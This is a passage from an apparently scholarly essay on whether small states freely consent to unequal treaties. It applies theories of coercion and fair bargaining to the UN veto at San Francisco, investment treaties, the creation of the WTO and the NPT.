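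Joseph Raz agrees only in part with Olsaretti, with whom he is often grouped. He held that people need an adequate range of options to live autonomously, and bad luck can take options away as well as threats can. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* lists him with Wertheimer among those who use a moral baseline for coercion. On Raz's view, a state could therefore lack the options it needs to govern itself even though nobody has coerced it.

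Olsaretti developed her view partly in opposition to Nozick, who also wrote about voluntary choice in general. He tied it to rights, so that a worker whose only job offer is terrible accepts it voluntarily if nobody violated rights in bringing the situation about. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that this definition underlies libertarian defences of the unregulated market. The dispute closely resembles the one about treaties, since in both people defend an unequal result by saying that everyone agreed to it. A reply to her, *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, addresses whether libertarians who accept her account of voluntary action must give up their opposition to redistributive taxation and market regulation.

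The usual objection to her account is that it would undermine too many agreements. A cancer patient may agree to surgery only because the alternative is death, yet Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, points out that this does not invalidate the patient's consent. If it did, surgeons could not operate on the people who most need surgery. The strength of the pressure does not seem to determine whether consent is valid either. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* compares offering a sofa's owner a million pounds, which she needs for a mortgage, with threatening to beat her unless she sells. The offer may be harder to resist, but only the threat invalidates her consent.

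This objection is strong if the question is whether consent gives someone permission to act, but Olsaretti's claim is about when people should be held responsible for their choices and bear some of the resulting burdens. The cancer patient's consent makes the operation permissible, but she can still object if the surgeon charges her everything she owns. In the argument from consent, a state's signature is supposed to defeat its complaint about the terms, so Olsaretti's standard seems closer to the right one than a test of whether the signature was valid.

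### A small state and its supplier

Suppose that a small state needs a computing service to run its hospitals and power grid, and only one large state can provide it. The large state makes the service conditional on the small state signing a two-tier treaty. The small state signs because it could not keep its people's lives at an acceptable standard without the service. The table gives the results for four versions of this case.

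| What the large state does | Threat on the expected baseline? | Threat on the moral baseline? | No acceptable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never supplied the service, and will start if the small state signs | No | Only if it already owed the service | Yes |
| Has supplied it for years without promising to go on, and will stop unless the small state signs | Yes | Only if years of supply created a right to more | Yes |
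| Has promised ten more years of supply, and will stop unless the small state signs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has never supplied it, wrongfully keeps other sellers away, and will start if the small state signs | No | Yes | Yes |

Nozick and Wertheimer disagree about the supplier that made no promise. If years of supply create no right to more, the two baselines differ. Nozick would use the one the small state prefers, in which the service continues, so he would call the proposal a threat. Wertheimer would say that the large state has only declined to continue a favour, which is not wrongful. Frankfurt's merchant gives Wertheimer some support, since a supplier can surely raise its price or leave the market. But the large state would keep supplying if the small state changed its policy on something else, which looks more like the blackmail case.

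Suppose a large state will provide a service only if a small state signs a treaty. If the treaty only restricts dangerous uses of the service, the large state is acting roughly like a careful seller who refuses to sell to people who will not follow safety rules. The condition is harder to justify as part of the sale if the treaty makes the small state give up an unrelated industry.

When the supplier has promised ten more years, the proposal is clearly wrongful, but under Wertheimer's second test the small state might still have a reasonable choice. It might be able to ration the service, sue for breach and find another supplier within a year or two. In that case the large state has wronged it without coercing it into the treaty. The assumption that only one state can provide the service rules this out, but in practice the parties often dispute such assumptions.

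The supplier that keeps other sellers away resembles the employer in an example of Zimmerman's, who offers a destitute man on an island work for a pittance. The offer improves the man's situation, but the employer also stops him from building a boat to reach the mainland, where he could find better work. Zimmerman concluded that the offer itself was coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that disagreement about this may be mostly verbal, because one can say that the coercion lies in stopping him from building the boat. Either way, the man's acceptance does little to justify his wages.

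The right-hand column is the same in every row because it does not depend on who owed what. That helps when entitlements are unclear, but it leaves open who is responsible for the small state's situation. A large state that never owed the service and did nothing to create the need for it can admit that the small state had no acceptable alternative and still deny responsibility for that. The small state would then have to show that it was entitled to the service, or at least to better terms. It might cite a contract, assurances that led it to scrap a system of its own, or a general duty to meet basic needs. A defender of the treaty has to reject all such claims before the signature can do much to justify the terms.

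Joan McGregor gave less weight to the stronger party's past conduct and argued that using superior bargaining power can itself be coercive. The weaker party must depend on the stronger one, for instance because it has no other possible partner, and the stronger party must have influence over whether the weaker one suffers a serious harm, such as a loss of life, health or security. The stronger party coerces if it chooses to take advantage of this. All four versions of the supply case would probably meet these conditions. McGregor's account is attractive for relations between very unequal states, but it would count many agreements that help the weaker side as coerced. If nobody wrongfully created the dependence, others would call taking advantage of it exploitation. That is an objection to the terms, so it belongs to premise 3.

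### Who took the alternatives away

People who say that a state "had no choice" may mean that the state benefiting from the treaty threatened it, that somebody else did, or that its circumstances were bad without any threat. *Consent Under Pressure* (Millum 2013) starts from two widely held views about medicine, that consent is invalid if the person receiving it coerced the person giving it, and that it is valid if the pressure came from natural misfortune. It is harder to say whether consent is valid when a third party made the threat.

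In *Consent Under Pressure*, Millum argues that a third party's threat invalidates consent just as a threat from the recipient of the consent would, provided that it is illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision. He adds that this does not fully settle what the recipient should do. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) discusses a case that seems to count against treating all such threats alike. A man in danger from a criminal hires a bodyguard. He would not have paid for protection without the threat, but he still owes the bodyguard the fee. Enoch explains that people consent to one thing rather than another, and that the effect of their consent depends on what each side was already entitled to. The man was entitled to keep his money without interference from the criminal, but not to free protection from the bodyguard.

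Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, similarly argues that consent under a third party's threat is valid if two conditions are met. The person must have been able to choose among all the options that the recipient of the consent had a duty to offer, and the recipient must not have added any option that it had a duty to withhold because that option reduces the person's autonomy. Kiener (2021) holds that coercion invalidates consent if the recipient obtained the consent by means of the coercion, but not if the coercion merely motivated the person to give it.

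These views would lead to different judgements about a small state that accepts unequal terms from a protector because its neighbour is about to invade. On Millum's view, the neighbour's threat could invalidate the agreement even if the protector had done nothing wrong. On Gerver's view, it matters whether the protector already had a duty to help without those terms, perhaps under an earlier treaty. If it did, it was selling the small state help it already owed. The same question of prior duty arises about the minerals agreement that the United States made with Ukraine during Russia's invasion. If a protector had encouraged the invader to get its treaty signed, it would be hard to call the threat a third party's.

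The bodyguard case makes Gerver's approach more convincing than a rule that always invalidates consent given because of a third party's threats, since a threatened state needs to be able to make binding agreements with its friends. But a protector that had no part in the threat could still demand too much in return, and the small state's fear of its neighbour would do little to justify those terms.

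Wilkinson, who writes about poor women who become paid surrogates, accepts that a lack of options can raise a problem for consent when other people's coercion produced it. Thomas Pogge makes a broader claim about poor countries. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion*, he holds that rich states used their military and economic strength to create and maintain rules that reproduce severe inequality. Diana Tietjens Meyers similarly argues that a lack of decent work can be coercive when the global order sustains it. If they are right, the states that a poor state negotiates with may have helped create its weak bargaining position.

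Pogge's claim would not undermine consent to every agreement between a rich state and a poor one. Some needs have natural causes, such as drought, and a state can contribute to poverty in general without causing the particular need that led another to sign. Anyone who wants to set aside a state's consent on these grounds has to show how the other state contributed to that need. Powerful states can also worsen a small state's alternatives simply by going ahead without it, which Lloyd Gruber calls go-it-alone power. In those cases, the connection between the powerful states' actions and the small state's reason for signing is much more direct.

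### When a state is the one under pressure

Nearly all these accounts describe a person facing a choice, and some of them fit states badly. Frankfurt thought a coercive threat must arouse a desire so powerful that the victim will comply whether or not he thinks complying is reasonable. A frightened minister might meet that description, but a state has no single mind in which such a desire could arise. Accounts based on the options a state had are easier to apply, because officials and historians can examine those options without having to establish what anyone felt.

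Even then, it is not obvious whose options count. Officials make the decision, but it seems right to judge the alternatives by what they would mean for the population, because Olsaretti's standard is well-being and a state has none apart from that of its people. If the large state cut off its computing service, patients might die while the ministers who negotiated the treaty went to private clinics abroad. The cut-off might instead bring down the government and do little harm to anyone else. If the government signed to avoid that outcome, its signing would not show that its people lacked an acceptable alternative.

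A state's reasons for signing are also mixed. One minister may support the treaty for its benefits, another from fear of the cut-off, and a third because the president told her to. This is a bigger problem for Olsaretti's account than for Nozick's, which requires only that the wish to avoid the threatened consequence be part of the reason. Olsaretti's account depends on whether the state signed *because* it had no acceptable alternative. A practical test would be whether it would still have signed if it had had one. Cabinet minutes and parliamentary debates can help answer that, but governments have reasons to exaggerate both their enthusiasm and their helplessness.

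The largest difference is probably time, since the robber's victim has seconds to decide and a state may negotiate for years. It can look for other suppliers, join with other small states, ask for concessions and wait for a change of government on the other side. This makes it harder for a state to show that it had no reasonable choice at the end. But a long negotiation is only weak evidence of freedom, because a large state can use the same years to buy up competing suppliers or make the small one more dependent. The test is whether the small state could in fact improve its alternatives during that time.

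A large state's threats may also be less credible than they look. If it stops supplying the service, it loses a customer and frightens its others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that once the victim has refused, carrying out a threat often does the threatener no good. The threatener may have to bind itself in advance, or carry out the threat anyway to protect its reputation. A small state can sometimes call the bluff, but a government that misjudges the other side's intentions risks other people's lives, so giving in may be reasonable even when it thinks the threat is probably empty.

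People who dispute a contract can usually find out what each was entitled to, because they share a legal system with courts and police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that international relations have no central authority to make predictable and enforceable rules. Some entitlements between states are still clear. For example, a state may not invade its neighbour, and it must honour a supply contract. But no court can tell a small state whether it has a right to buy a technology that its hospitals have come to need, and under Wertheimer's tests that question must be settled before anyone can say whether the state signed freely.

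## Treaties that leave outsiders worse off than before

A state can sign a treaty willingly, without being threatened, and still end up worse off than it was before the treaty existed. This happens when other states have go-it-alone power, meaning they can worsen its position by going ahead without it. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) uses this idea to explain why states join institutions they would have preferred nobody to create.

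### Gaining and losing by the same signature

Suppose a small state sells most of its exports to two large neighbours, under an arrangement worth 10 to it. The neighbours want a closer union with each other and can form one without the small state. Once they do, trade and investment shift towards the union, and the small state would get only 4 by staying outside. The neighbours offer to let it in on terms worth 7. It joins because that leaves it 3 better off than staying outside, though it is 3 worse off than under the old arrangement, which is no longer available.

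This requires that the large states find the union worthwhile even if the small state stays out, and that their union makes outsiders worse off. Otherwise the small state could refuse and keep its 10, so it would have no reason to accept 7. But the large states need not threaten anyone, and they may not even care whether the small state joins.

The small state's ratification shows only that it preferred 7 to 4. It would also have ratified if the old arrangement had been worth 2, and the treaty would then have been a large improvement. So a long list of ratifications is not evidence that a treaty made its members better off than before.

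Go-it-alone power also does not fully determine the terms. The small state would still have joined if its neighbours had offered it 5, and they could perhaps have offered 10 and still been better off themselves. A small state may therefore have separate complaints about losing the old arrangement and about the terms of the new one.

Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions when balance-of-power considerations suggest they should not, but disagrees with him about why such institutions have become stronger and more numerous. That dispute matters less here, because anyone who argues from consent has to address go-it-alone power even if only a few treaties depend on it.

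### When removing the status quo wrongs a state

Three friends share a flat. Two of them find a better one and offer the third its smallest room. He cannot afford the old flat alone, so he takes the room, although he would rather they had all stayed. If the lease was up and nobody had promised to renew it, his friends did not wrong him by moving. His low rent depended on their living with him, and he had no right to that. But if they had promised to stay until the summer, and he had turned down another flat because of that promise, they still owe him something even though he accepted the small room.

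Similarly, a small state usually has no right to have its neighbours keep buying from it on the old terms. But they wrong it by stopping if they had promised to continue, just as the supplier had promised ten more years of its computing service.

A state can also have a complaint about how its outside option fell to 4. Some loss may be a by-product of the union, because firms inside it can trade more easily with each other. But the members might also agree to stop buying from outsiders until the outsiders join. Such a boycott is meant to change the small state's decision, and it looks much more like a threat. One test is whether the large states would have done the same thing if they had known that the small state would never join.

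Finally, the small state may not have deserved the 10. If it prospered by dumping waste into a shared river, a treaty among its neighbours that ends the practice leaves it worse off but does not wrong it, because it loses only what it was taking from others.

### The veto at San Francisco

Nearly every decision in the League of Nations had to be unanimous, so every state with a seat had a veto. The great powers' plan for the United Nations gave only five states a veto in the Security Council. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the great powers told the smaller states that there would be no Charter without that veto.

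Australia was the leading critic of the veto. According to a survey that its Department of External Affairs (1945) sent to diplomatic posts in May, it wanted to confine the veto to enforcement action, so that no great power could block the peaceful settlement of a dispute. It also wanted to stop any single great power from vetoing changes to the Charter. The great powers had settled their voting formula at Yalta, and other states found it hard to understand. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945) reports that New Zealand asked the four sponsoring governments exactly which decisions the veto covered, and that only Britain agreed to explain.

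Papers Past's *Voting Procedure*, a newspaper report from late May, claimed that the smaller states had both the will and the votes to defeat the great powers on peaceful settlement. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, was less hopeful. On 11 June he told his government in *Evatt to Chifley* (1945) that an amendment needed a two-thirds majority and that "under great pressure most countries will yield". He wrote that Australia would insist on a vote and lose it, but would not endanger the Charter.

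Evatt reported in a second cable on 13 June that the amendment got 10 votes, with 20 against, 15 abstentions and 5 states absent. Its supporters included New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had declared support for Australia's general position. Evatt called the result remarkable evidence that the conference agreed with him. That overstated his support, since the amendment lost two to one, but he was probably right that the count understated the opposition to the veto. Even if all fifteen abstainers had voted with Australia, the amendment would have had only 25 votes out of 45, well short of two-thirds.

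The great powers refused to join the UN except on their own terms. They did not take away anything the smaller states already had, as powerful states do in Gruber's account. Suppose the world without a Charter was worth 10 to a small state, the Charter with the full veto 12, and one with a narrower veto 14. A small state that signed was then better off than before, and its complaint is that the great powers used their ability to withhold the whole Charter to keep part of the benefit. The great powers also had some go-it-alone power, because Article 2 of the Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as necessary for peace, so a state that stayed out could still have been subject to the Council's decisions.

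It matters whether the warning was true. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, quotes the judge Richard Goldstone, who has no doubt that the great powers would have refused to join without permanent membership and the veto. James argues that the number, holders and scope of the vetoes were open until the last few days. Both views can be correct, since the great powers might have insisted on a veto but accepted a different one. A defender of the smaller states' consent would have to show that the great powers would have abandoned the UN rather than give up the power to block conciliation.

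Time reported during the conference that the United States, Britain, China and France wanted to issue an interpretation that went a small way towards meeting the objections, while the Soviet Union held to the letter of Yalta. According to James, Stalin justified his demand for a broad veto by recalling that the League had expelled his country. So at least one of the five may have meant its refusal. The smaller states could not be sure, and they had just come through a world war, so most reasonably chose not to test it.

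### Investment treaties and competition among the weak

In the next case nobody powerful had to remove the status quo, because weaker states did it to each other. A bilateral investment treaty protects investors from one country in another, usually by letting them take the host government to binding arbitration. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman (1998), in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them*, counts 1,010 such treaties by July 1996, most of them between a developed and a developing country. (LDCs are less developed countries.)

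Guzman was puzzled that the same developing countries had fought against weaker protections. Under the older Hull Rule, a government that took a foreigner's property owed "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. Developing countries rejected this rule after the Second World War, and in 1973 the UN General Assembly backed their position on control of natural resources by 108 votes to 1. Yet West Germany had signed the first investment treaty, with Pakistan, in 1959, and had more than forty by the mid-1970s. These treaties usually protected investors more strongly than the Hull Rule had.

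Guzman explains this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by making a certain choice, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if everyone makes it. The numbers from the earlier example illustrate this. Two poor countries compete for the same investors. If neither signs a treaty, each gets 10. If only one signs, it attracts investors away from the other and gets 12, leaving the other with 4. If both sign, neither has an advantage and each gets 7. Each country therefore does better by signing, since it gets 12 rather than 10 if the other doesn't sign, and 7 rather than 4 if the other does. So both sign, and each ends up with 3 less than if neither had signed.

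The losses come from countries bidding against each other for investment. An investor will hesitate to build a factory in a country that can change the terms afterwards. A treaty makes the country's promises credible, so countries can compete by promising tax breaks or looser regulation. If the factory is worth the same to two countries, they will keep raising their offers until the winner gains nothing. If it is worth 10 to one and 8 to the other, the first can win by giving up slightly more than 8 and keep slightly less than 2. Without treaties, a host can take more from each investment after it is made, but gets fewer investments.

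Guzman considers the argument that treaties requiring consent must benefit developing countries, because any country can decline to make binding promises. He replies that what is good for each country acting alone may be bad for the group. He thinks the treaties make the world economy more efficient but probably reduce the welfare of developing countries overall. The second claim is uncertain because, without any treaties, these countries might have lost so much investment that they would have been worse off as a group.

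It is hard to say who has wronged a country in this position. Its rivals had no duty to refuse treaties for its sake, and it was free to decline the treaty the richer country offered. The strongest complaint would be against the capital-exporting states as a group, if they turned to bilateral treaties because they could no longer get developing countries to accept the same rules collectively. But offering separate deals is not normally wrongful. The poorer country's consent therefore does more to legitimize the treaty than it would if someone had deliberately taken away its old position, even though its gains and losses are the same in both cases.

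According to a commentary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), officials in many developing countries saw the treaties as tokens of goodwill with no real legal consequences, and typically learned otherwise only when investors brought claims against their countries. This rival explanation could also account for Guzman's puzzle, since a government might oppose investor protection in New York while its officials at home signed treaties they thought were harmless. If it is right, the main defect in these countries' consent was that they did not understand the treaties, and a better-informed government might have refused.

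### The end of the Uruguay Round

The creation of the World Trade Organization (WTO) fits Gruber's account more closely. An earlier treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), had governed its members' trade since 1947. GATT members made decisions by consensus, so any member could in principle block one. In the Uruguay Round of talks, which ended in 1994, the United States and the European Community wanted new agreements on intellectual property and trade in services. Many developing countries opposed these. They wanted rich countries to cut farm subsidies, but the agreement on offer on farm subsidies was weak.

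Drawing on a 2002 article by Richard Steinberg, the philosopher Thomas Christiano describes in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015) how the two largest economies bypassed the consensus rule. They left the GATT of 1947 and joined a nearly identical GATT of 1994 together with the new agreements. Countries had to accept the whole package, an approach known as the single undertaking. Developing countries signed because, if they had refused, they would have kept their veto in the old organisation but lost their trade benefits with the two largest markets.

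Some of these countries may have been worse off than before. Steinberg, quoted by Christiano, says that India, South Korea and Thailand gave much deeper concessions than they received, while the United States received deeper ones than it gave. Several economic models predicted that the gains would go disproportionately to developed countries and that some developing ones would suffer a net loss, at least in the short run. Christiano writes that developing countries benefited, though most of the benefits went elsewhere. These claims are compatible if some developing countries gained and others lost. For a country that lost, the old GATT might have been worth 10, the new package 7 and exclusion from both 4. For one that gained, the numbers might have been 10, 11 and 4. Both would have signed to avoid exclusion, so we cannot tell from a country's signature whether it gained or lost.

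The United States and the European Community arguably wronged the countries that lost. The GATT allowed its members to withdraw, and none of them had promised to stay forever, but other members had built up their trade under it for more than four decades. More importantly, the two economies still had a use for the old rules, which they re-enacted almost at once. They also could have kept the GATT and made a separate agreement on intellectual property with anyone who wanted it, so the new agreements did not require ending the old benefits. By leaving, they made other countries lose those benefits if they refused the new agreements, which by the earlier test is close to a threat. They also took away most of the consensus rule's value to the countries that needed it most.

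### Christiano on fair bargaining

Christiano thinks state consent should remain the main basis for the legitimacy of international law, because states are still by far the best means of making power answerable to people. But he thinks agreements need more than the absence of coercion. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he adds that they must come from a fair process of negotiation, which he admits states cannot fully achieve at present.

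He starts with agreements between individuals. For a single agreement to be fair, both sides need equal access to the information relevant to their interests and an equal opportunity to refuse or leave. These conditions give them roughly equal bargaining power. They rest on a more general principle that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it.

How power should be divided then depends on how stakes are measured. A party's *actual* stakes reflect its current resources, so a poor person has more at stake in a job offer than a rich one. Its *ex ante* stakes are how far the agreement could advance its legitimate interests, leaving aside differences in wealth. Christiano holds that power should be proportional to ex ante stakes. But when two parties must agree, the one with lower actual stakes tends to have more power because it can more easily walk away. Suppose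 a trade deal would raise a poor country's income by a tenth and a rich country's by a hundredth. The poor country will accept bad terms to avoid a delay that the rich one can tolerate. Christiano calls this the central puzzle about voluntary agreement.

Applied to states, his principles for apportioning bargaining power are roughly these:

- Power should be proportional to population, other things being equal, so giving every state equal power would be unfair to the people of large ones.
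- Power should not be proportional to wealth.
- A state that depends more on the matter under negotiation should have more say than an otherwise similar state that depends on it less.
- A state may fairly have less power if its present generation is responsible for its poverty, which usually requires that it be a democracy.
- Further inequality may be acceptable if the international community needs it to make good decisions efficiently.

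The Uruguay Round met neither of Christiano's conditions for a fair agreement. In 1994 the United States and the European Community had about half of the world's economic output but far less than half of its population. Their power came from their markets, because they could walk away more easily than countries that depended on access to those markets. Information was unequal too. Rich countries sent large teams of experts to trade conferences, while poor ones often could not afford more than one representative. Some poor countries did not know how weak the agreement on farm subsidies was.

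Christiano also describes unfair advantage-taking, which is getting someone to do something for you by violating a duty you owe them. In his example, a rescuer who could easily save a drowning person demands a very high price first. The promise to pay creates little obligation. Applying this to trade requires showing that the rich countries already owed the poor ones better terms. He thinks states must cooperate to relieve severe poverty, but he takes no position on the disputes over patents and subsidies. His account therefore supports a firmer judgement about the bargaining than about its results, which might be defended on other grounds. He concludes only that unfair bargaining may diminish an institution's legitimacy, not that developing countries could ignore the WTO's rules.

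On Christiano's account, a small state can also be wrong to refuse a treaty. Some aims, such as preserving peace and avoiding environmental catastrophe, are morally mandatory, and states need to cooperate to achieve them. A state may decline a particular treaty if it has reasons that reasonable people could accept and proposes an alternative. If its reasons are irrational, or it only wants to benefit from others' efforts, other states may pressure it and sometimes coerce it. In 1994, a developing country that feared stricter patents would put medicines out of reach had a reasonable objection, so these grounds would not have justified much pressure on it.

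The same standard can be applied to the great powers at San Francisco, since peace is one of the mandatory aims. A great power could reasonably refuse to join an organisation that might send its soldiers to war, or use force against it, without its agreement. That supports a veto over enforcement but does little to support the veto over conciliation that Australia wanted to remove. Christiano's allowance for efficient decisions helps the great powers' case somewhat, because the League's many vetoes had often prevented it from acting, but by the same reasoning a narrower veto would have been better still.

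The principle about population would give a country of half a million people almost no bargaining power over a treaty with a country of a hundred million, unless the smaller country depended on the treaty far more. Christiano partly protects the smaller country by requiring its consent, so that a majority elsewhere cannot impose rules on it. But go-it-alone power can make the right to refuse nearly useless, since a state that refuses still gets only 4. Christiano also admits that he has not worked out rules that would put his principles into practice, and that no international body can redistribute resources as a national government can.

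### Hard bargaining and coalitions

A defender of unequal treaties can reply that all this is normal. Every negotiator considers what happens without a deal, and the side that needs the deal less usually gets more. If that discredited an agreement, it would discredit almost every treaty between a large state and a small one. And if a poor country's promises counted for less because it was poor, other countries might not want to negotiate with it.

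This reply is a good reason not to treat such treaties as void, and a fairly good one for expecting states to comply with them. It is a weaker answer to a complaint about the terms. Hard bargaining is not fair just because it is common, and most countries restrict it at home, for example through minimum wages and rules against unconscionable contracts. The reply also works better when a large state merely uses its own good alternatives than when it deliberately worsens the other side's.

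Small states sometimes have bargaining power. At San Francisco they lost the vote on the veto, but Australia and its allies enlarged the role of the General Assembly and won more recognition for the UN's economic and social work, according to Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History*. Two days before the vote, Evatt welcomed his government's message about the advantages Australia had already obtained. James notes that delegates weighed the veto against many other questions, so perhaps nobody wanted the whole resulting package. A state that gave way on one point but won on others has less to complain about than one that won nothing.

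Christiano compares coalitions of developing countries to trade unions. In the Uruguay Round these coalitions were weak, and developed countries detached members one at a time with small side payments. The coalitions later grew stronger. They softened the effect of the intellectual property agreement, and in the next round, begun at Doha, they helped produce a deadlock instead of another bad bargain. But many of the poorest countries felt that coalitions made up mainly of India, China and Brazil did not represent them well. Small states were also divided at San Francisco, which The Nation's *San Francisco Conference* described as a tug-of-war between five great states and a crowd of small ones, with some of the small ones pulling on their patrons' side.

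Coalitions also need a setting in which to form. Developing countries could win a vote of 108 to 1 in the General Assembly, but two governments negotiate an investment treaty, so each country had to decide alone whether to accept one. Even in a multilateral negotiation, a coalition has power only if the large states need its members. Suppose two large states get 12 from the status quo, 20 from a union that everyone joins, and 15 from a union that one small state stays out of. They will go ahead whatever that state does. But if ten small states refuse together, and the union without them is worth only 11 to the large states, the large states have to offer better terms or keep the status quo.

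## How non-nuclear states came to join the NPT, and what they were promised

In the 1960s the non-nuclear states had bargaining power that small states often lack. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it would have achieved little for them if West Germany, Italy, Sweden and Japan had all stayed out. These states also had years to negotiate. The NPT is therefore a strong candidate for a two-tier treaty that rests on free agreement.

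### From the Irish resolution to the vote of June 1968

The NPT's unequal obligations for nuclear and non-nuclear states began as a proposal from a small country, Ireland, rather than from the great powers. Ireland had campaigned at the UN since 1958 against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. Under the proposed treaty, states with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them, and other states would promise not to make or acquire any. Articles I and II of the NPT require roughly the same. The veto over amendments, however, came from the great powers' drafts.

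For several years the main obstacle to a treaty was the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet whose nuclear missiles the allies would have controlled jointly. The Soviet Union feared that the fleet would give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. In 1965, the General Assembly asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

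After Washington dropped its plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty between themselves. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and set no time limit on the treaty.

Other states then bargained over this text. Mexico proposed an article on disarmament negotiations and stronger language on peaceful nuclear energy. Switzerland, which had no seat on the committee, sent a memorandum objecting that non-nuclear states could not commit themselves indefinitely without guarantees that the nuclear powers were moving towards disarmament. West Germany and Italy also opposed an unlimited term. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) recount in *A subtle call to greatness* that the superpowers had to back down on the unlimited term.

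| What non-nuclear states sought | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | A right to peaceful use, an undertaking to share equipment and know-how, and cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions |
| Disarmament | A duty to negotiate in good faith, with no timetable or list of steps |
| A limited term | Twenty-five years, then a conference to decide on extension |
| Regular reviews | One conference after five years, and more if a majority of parties asks for them |
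| A ban on all nuclear tests | A mention of the aim in the preamble |
| A promise not to use nuclear weapons against them | Nothing, though the Security Council passed a separate resolution on security assurances |
| Inspections for everyone | Inspections for non-nuclear states only |

The non-nuclear states gained most on nuclear energy and the treaty's time limit, and least on clauses that would have restricted what the superpowers did with their own weapons. The time limit was supposed to make up for this, because the nuclear powers would have to ask for an extension in 1995.

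On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions and four members not voting (roll call in UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted no, and thirteen of the abstainers were African. West Germany, Switzerland and South Korea were not UN members and had no vote.

The vote is weak evidence of consent, since it did not commit any state to join. Israel and Pakistan voted yes but never joined, while all four states that voted no are now parties.

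### States that wanted the treaty

Ireland was the first state to ratify the NPT, in July 1968. Mexico had already led the negotiation of the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, in which Latin American states renounced nuclear weapons on equal terms with each other, so it had to give up little more to join the NPT.

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Verdier groups Mexico with Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco as states at peace with their neighbours that wanted American fuel for research reactors and other peaceful projects. He thinks some of them would have renounced nuclear weapons for much less than the treaty offered. These states' consent looks free on almost any account, because going without reactor fuel would have been inconvenient but bearable, and a supplier may reasonably demand safeguards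 on uranium.

Sweden gave up more. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could develop nuclear weapons quickly and easily. He said Sweden did not want to, but its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare Sweden the choice. Sweden seems to have joined the NPT without being forced, but it was counting on others to restrain West Germany.

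### Allies under pressure

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that protection may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. This challenges a common explanation that American allies did without the weapons because American protection made them unnecessary. An ally in danger can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it has reason to want both the protection and its own bomb. The protector then has to threaten to abandon the ally militarily unless it gives up its programme, and promise to stay if it does. Whether the threat works depends on how much the ally needs the protector.

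Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the German evidence convincing and reports Gerzhoy's count that twelve of twenty-seven American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, including some that hosted large numbers of American troops. Miller is less satisfied with the account of what reassures an ally. When the Johnson administration removed an obstacle to the NPT by abandoning the Multilateral Force, West Germany began to show interest in nuclear weapons again.

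The American threat to bring its troops home from West Germany is a real example of the supplier cases. The United States had promised in the North Atlantic Treaty to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all, but not to keep hundreds of thousands of troops in Germany forever. Its threat was therefore like a supplier's threat to stop a service it had provided for years without a contract. It counts as a threat on Nozick's test, but on Wertheimer's it is wrongful only if West Germany had acquired a right to the troops. On Olsaretti's test, West Germany's choice to give up the bomb was not voluntary if it made that choice because facing the Soviet Union alone was not an acceptable alternative.

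It is less clear that the pressure explains West Germany's signature. The country had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. It signed the NPT in November 1969, a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc. Pressure may have ruled out a German bomb under earlier governments, and Brandt may then have signed willingly.

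In the 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb. According to Verdier, the United States stopped the sale by threatening to end deliveries to a reactor it was helping to build, while promising to keep its forces in the country. He describes a similar dispute with Taiwan in 1975 and 1976. Taiwan had already ratified the NPT in 1970, so the pressure helps to explain why it kept its promise rather than why it made it. That still matters for premise 5, because a state that stays in a treaty under threat of losing its protector is not clearly renewing its agreement.

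### Ukraine's exchange

When the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. Moscow kept control of the launch systems, so Ukraine could not readily have used the weapons, although it might have gained control in time. In November 1994 the Ukrainian parliament approved joining the NPT on the condition that the nuclear powers first sign a document guaranteeing Ukraine's security.

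The result was the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to defend it. Verdier counts American mediation and money as deciding factors in the decisions of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

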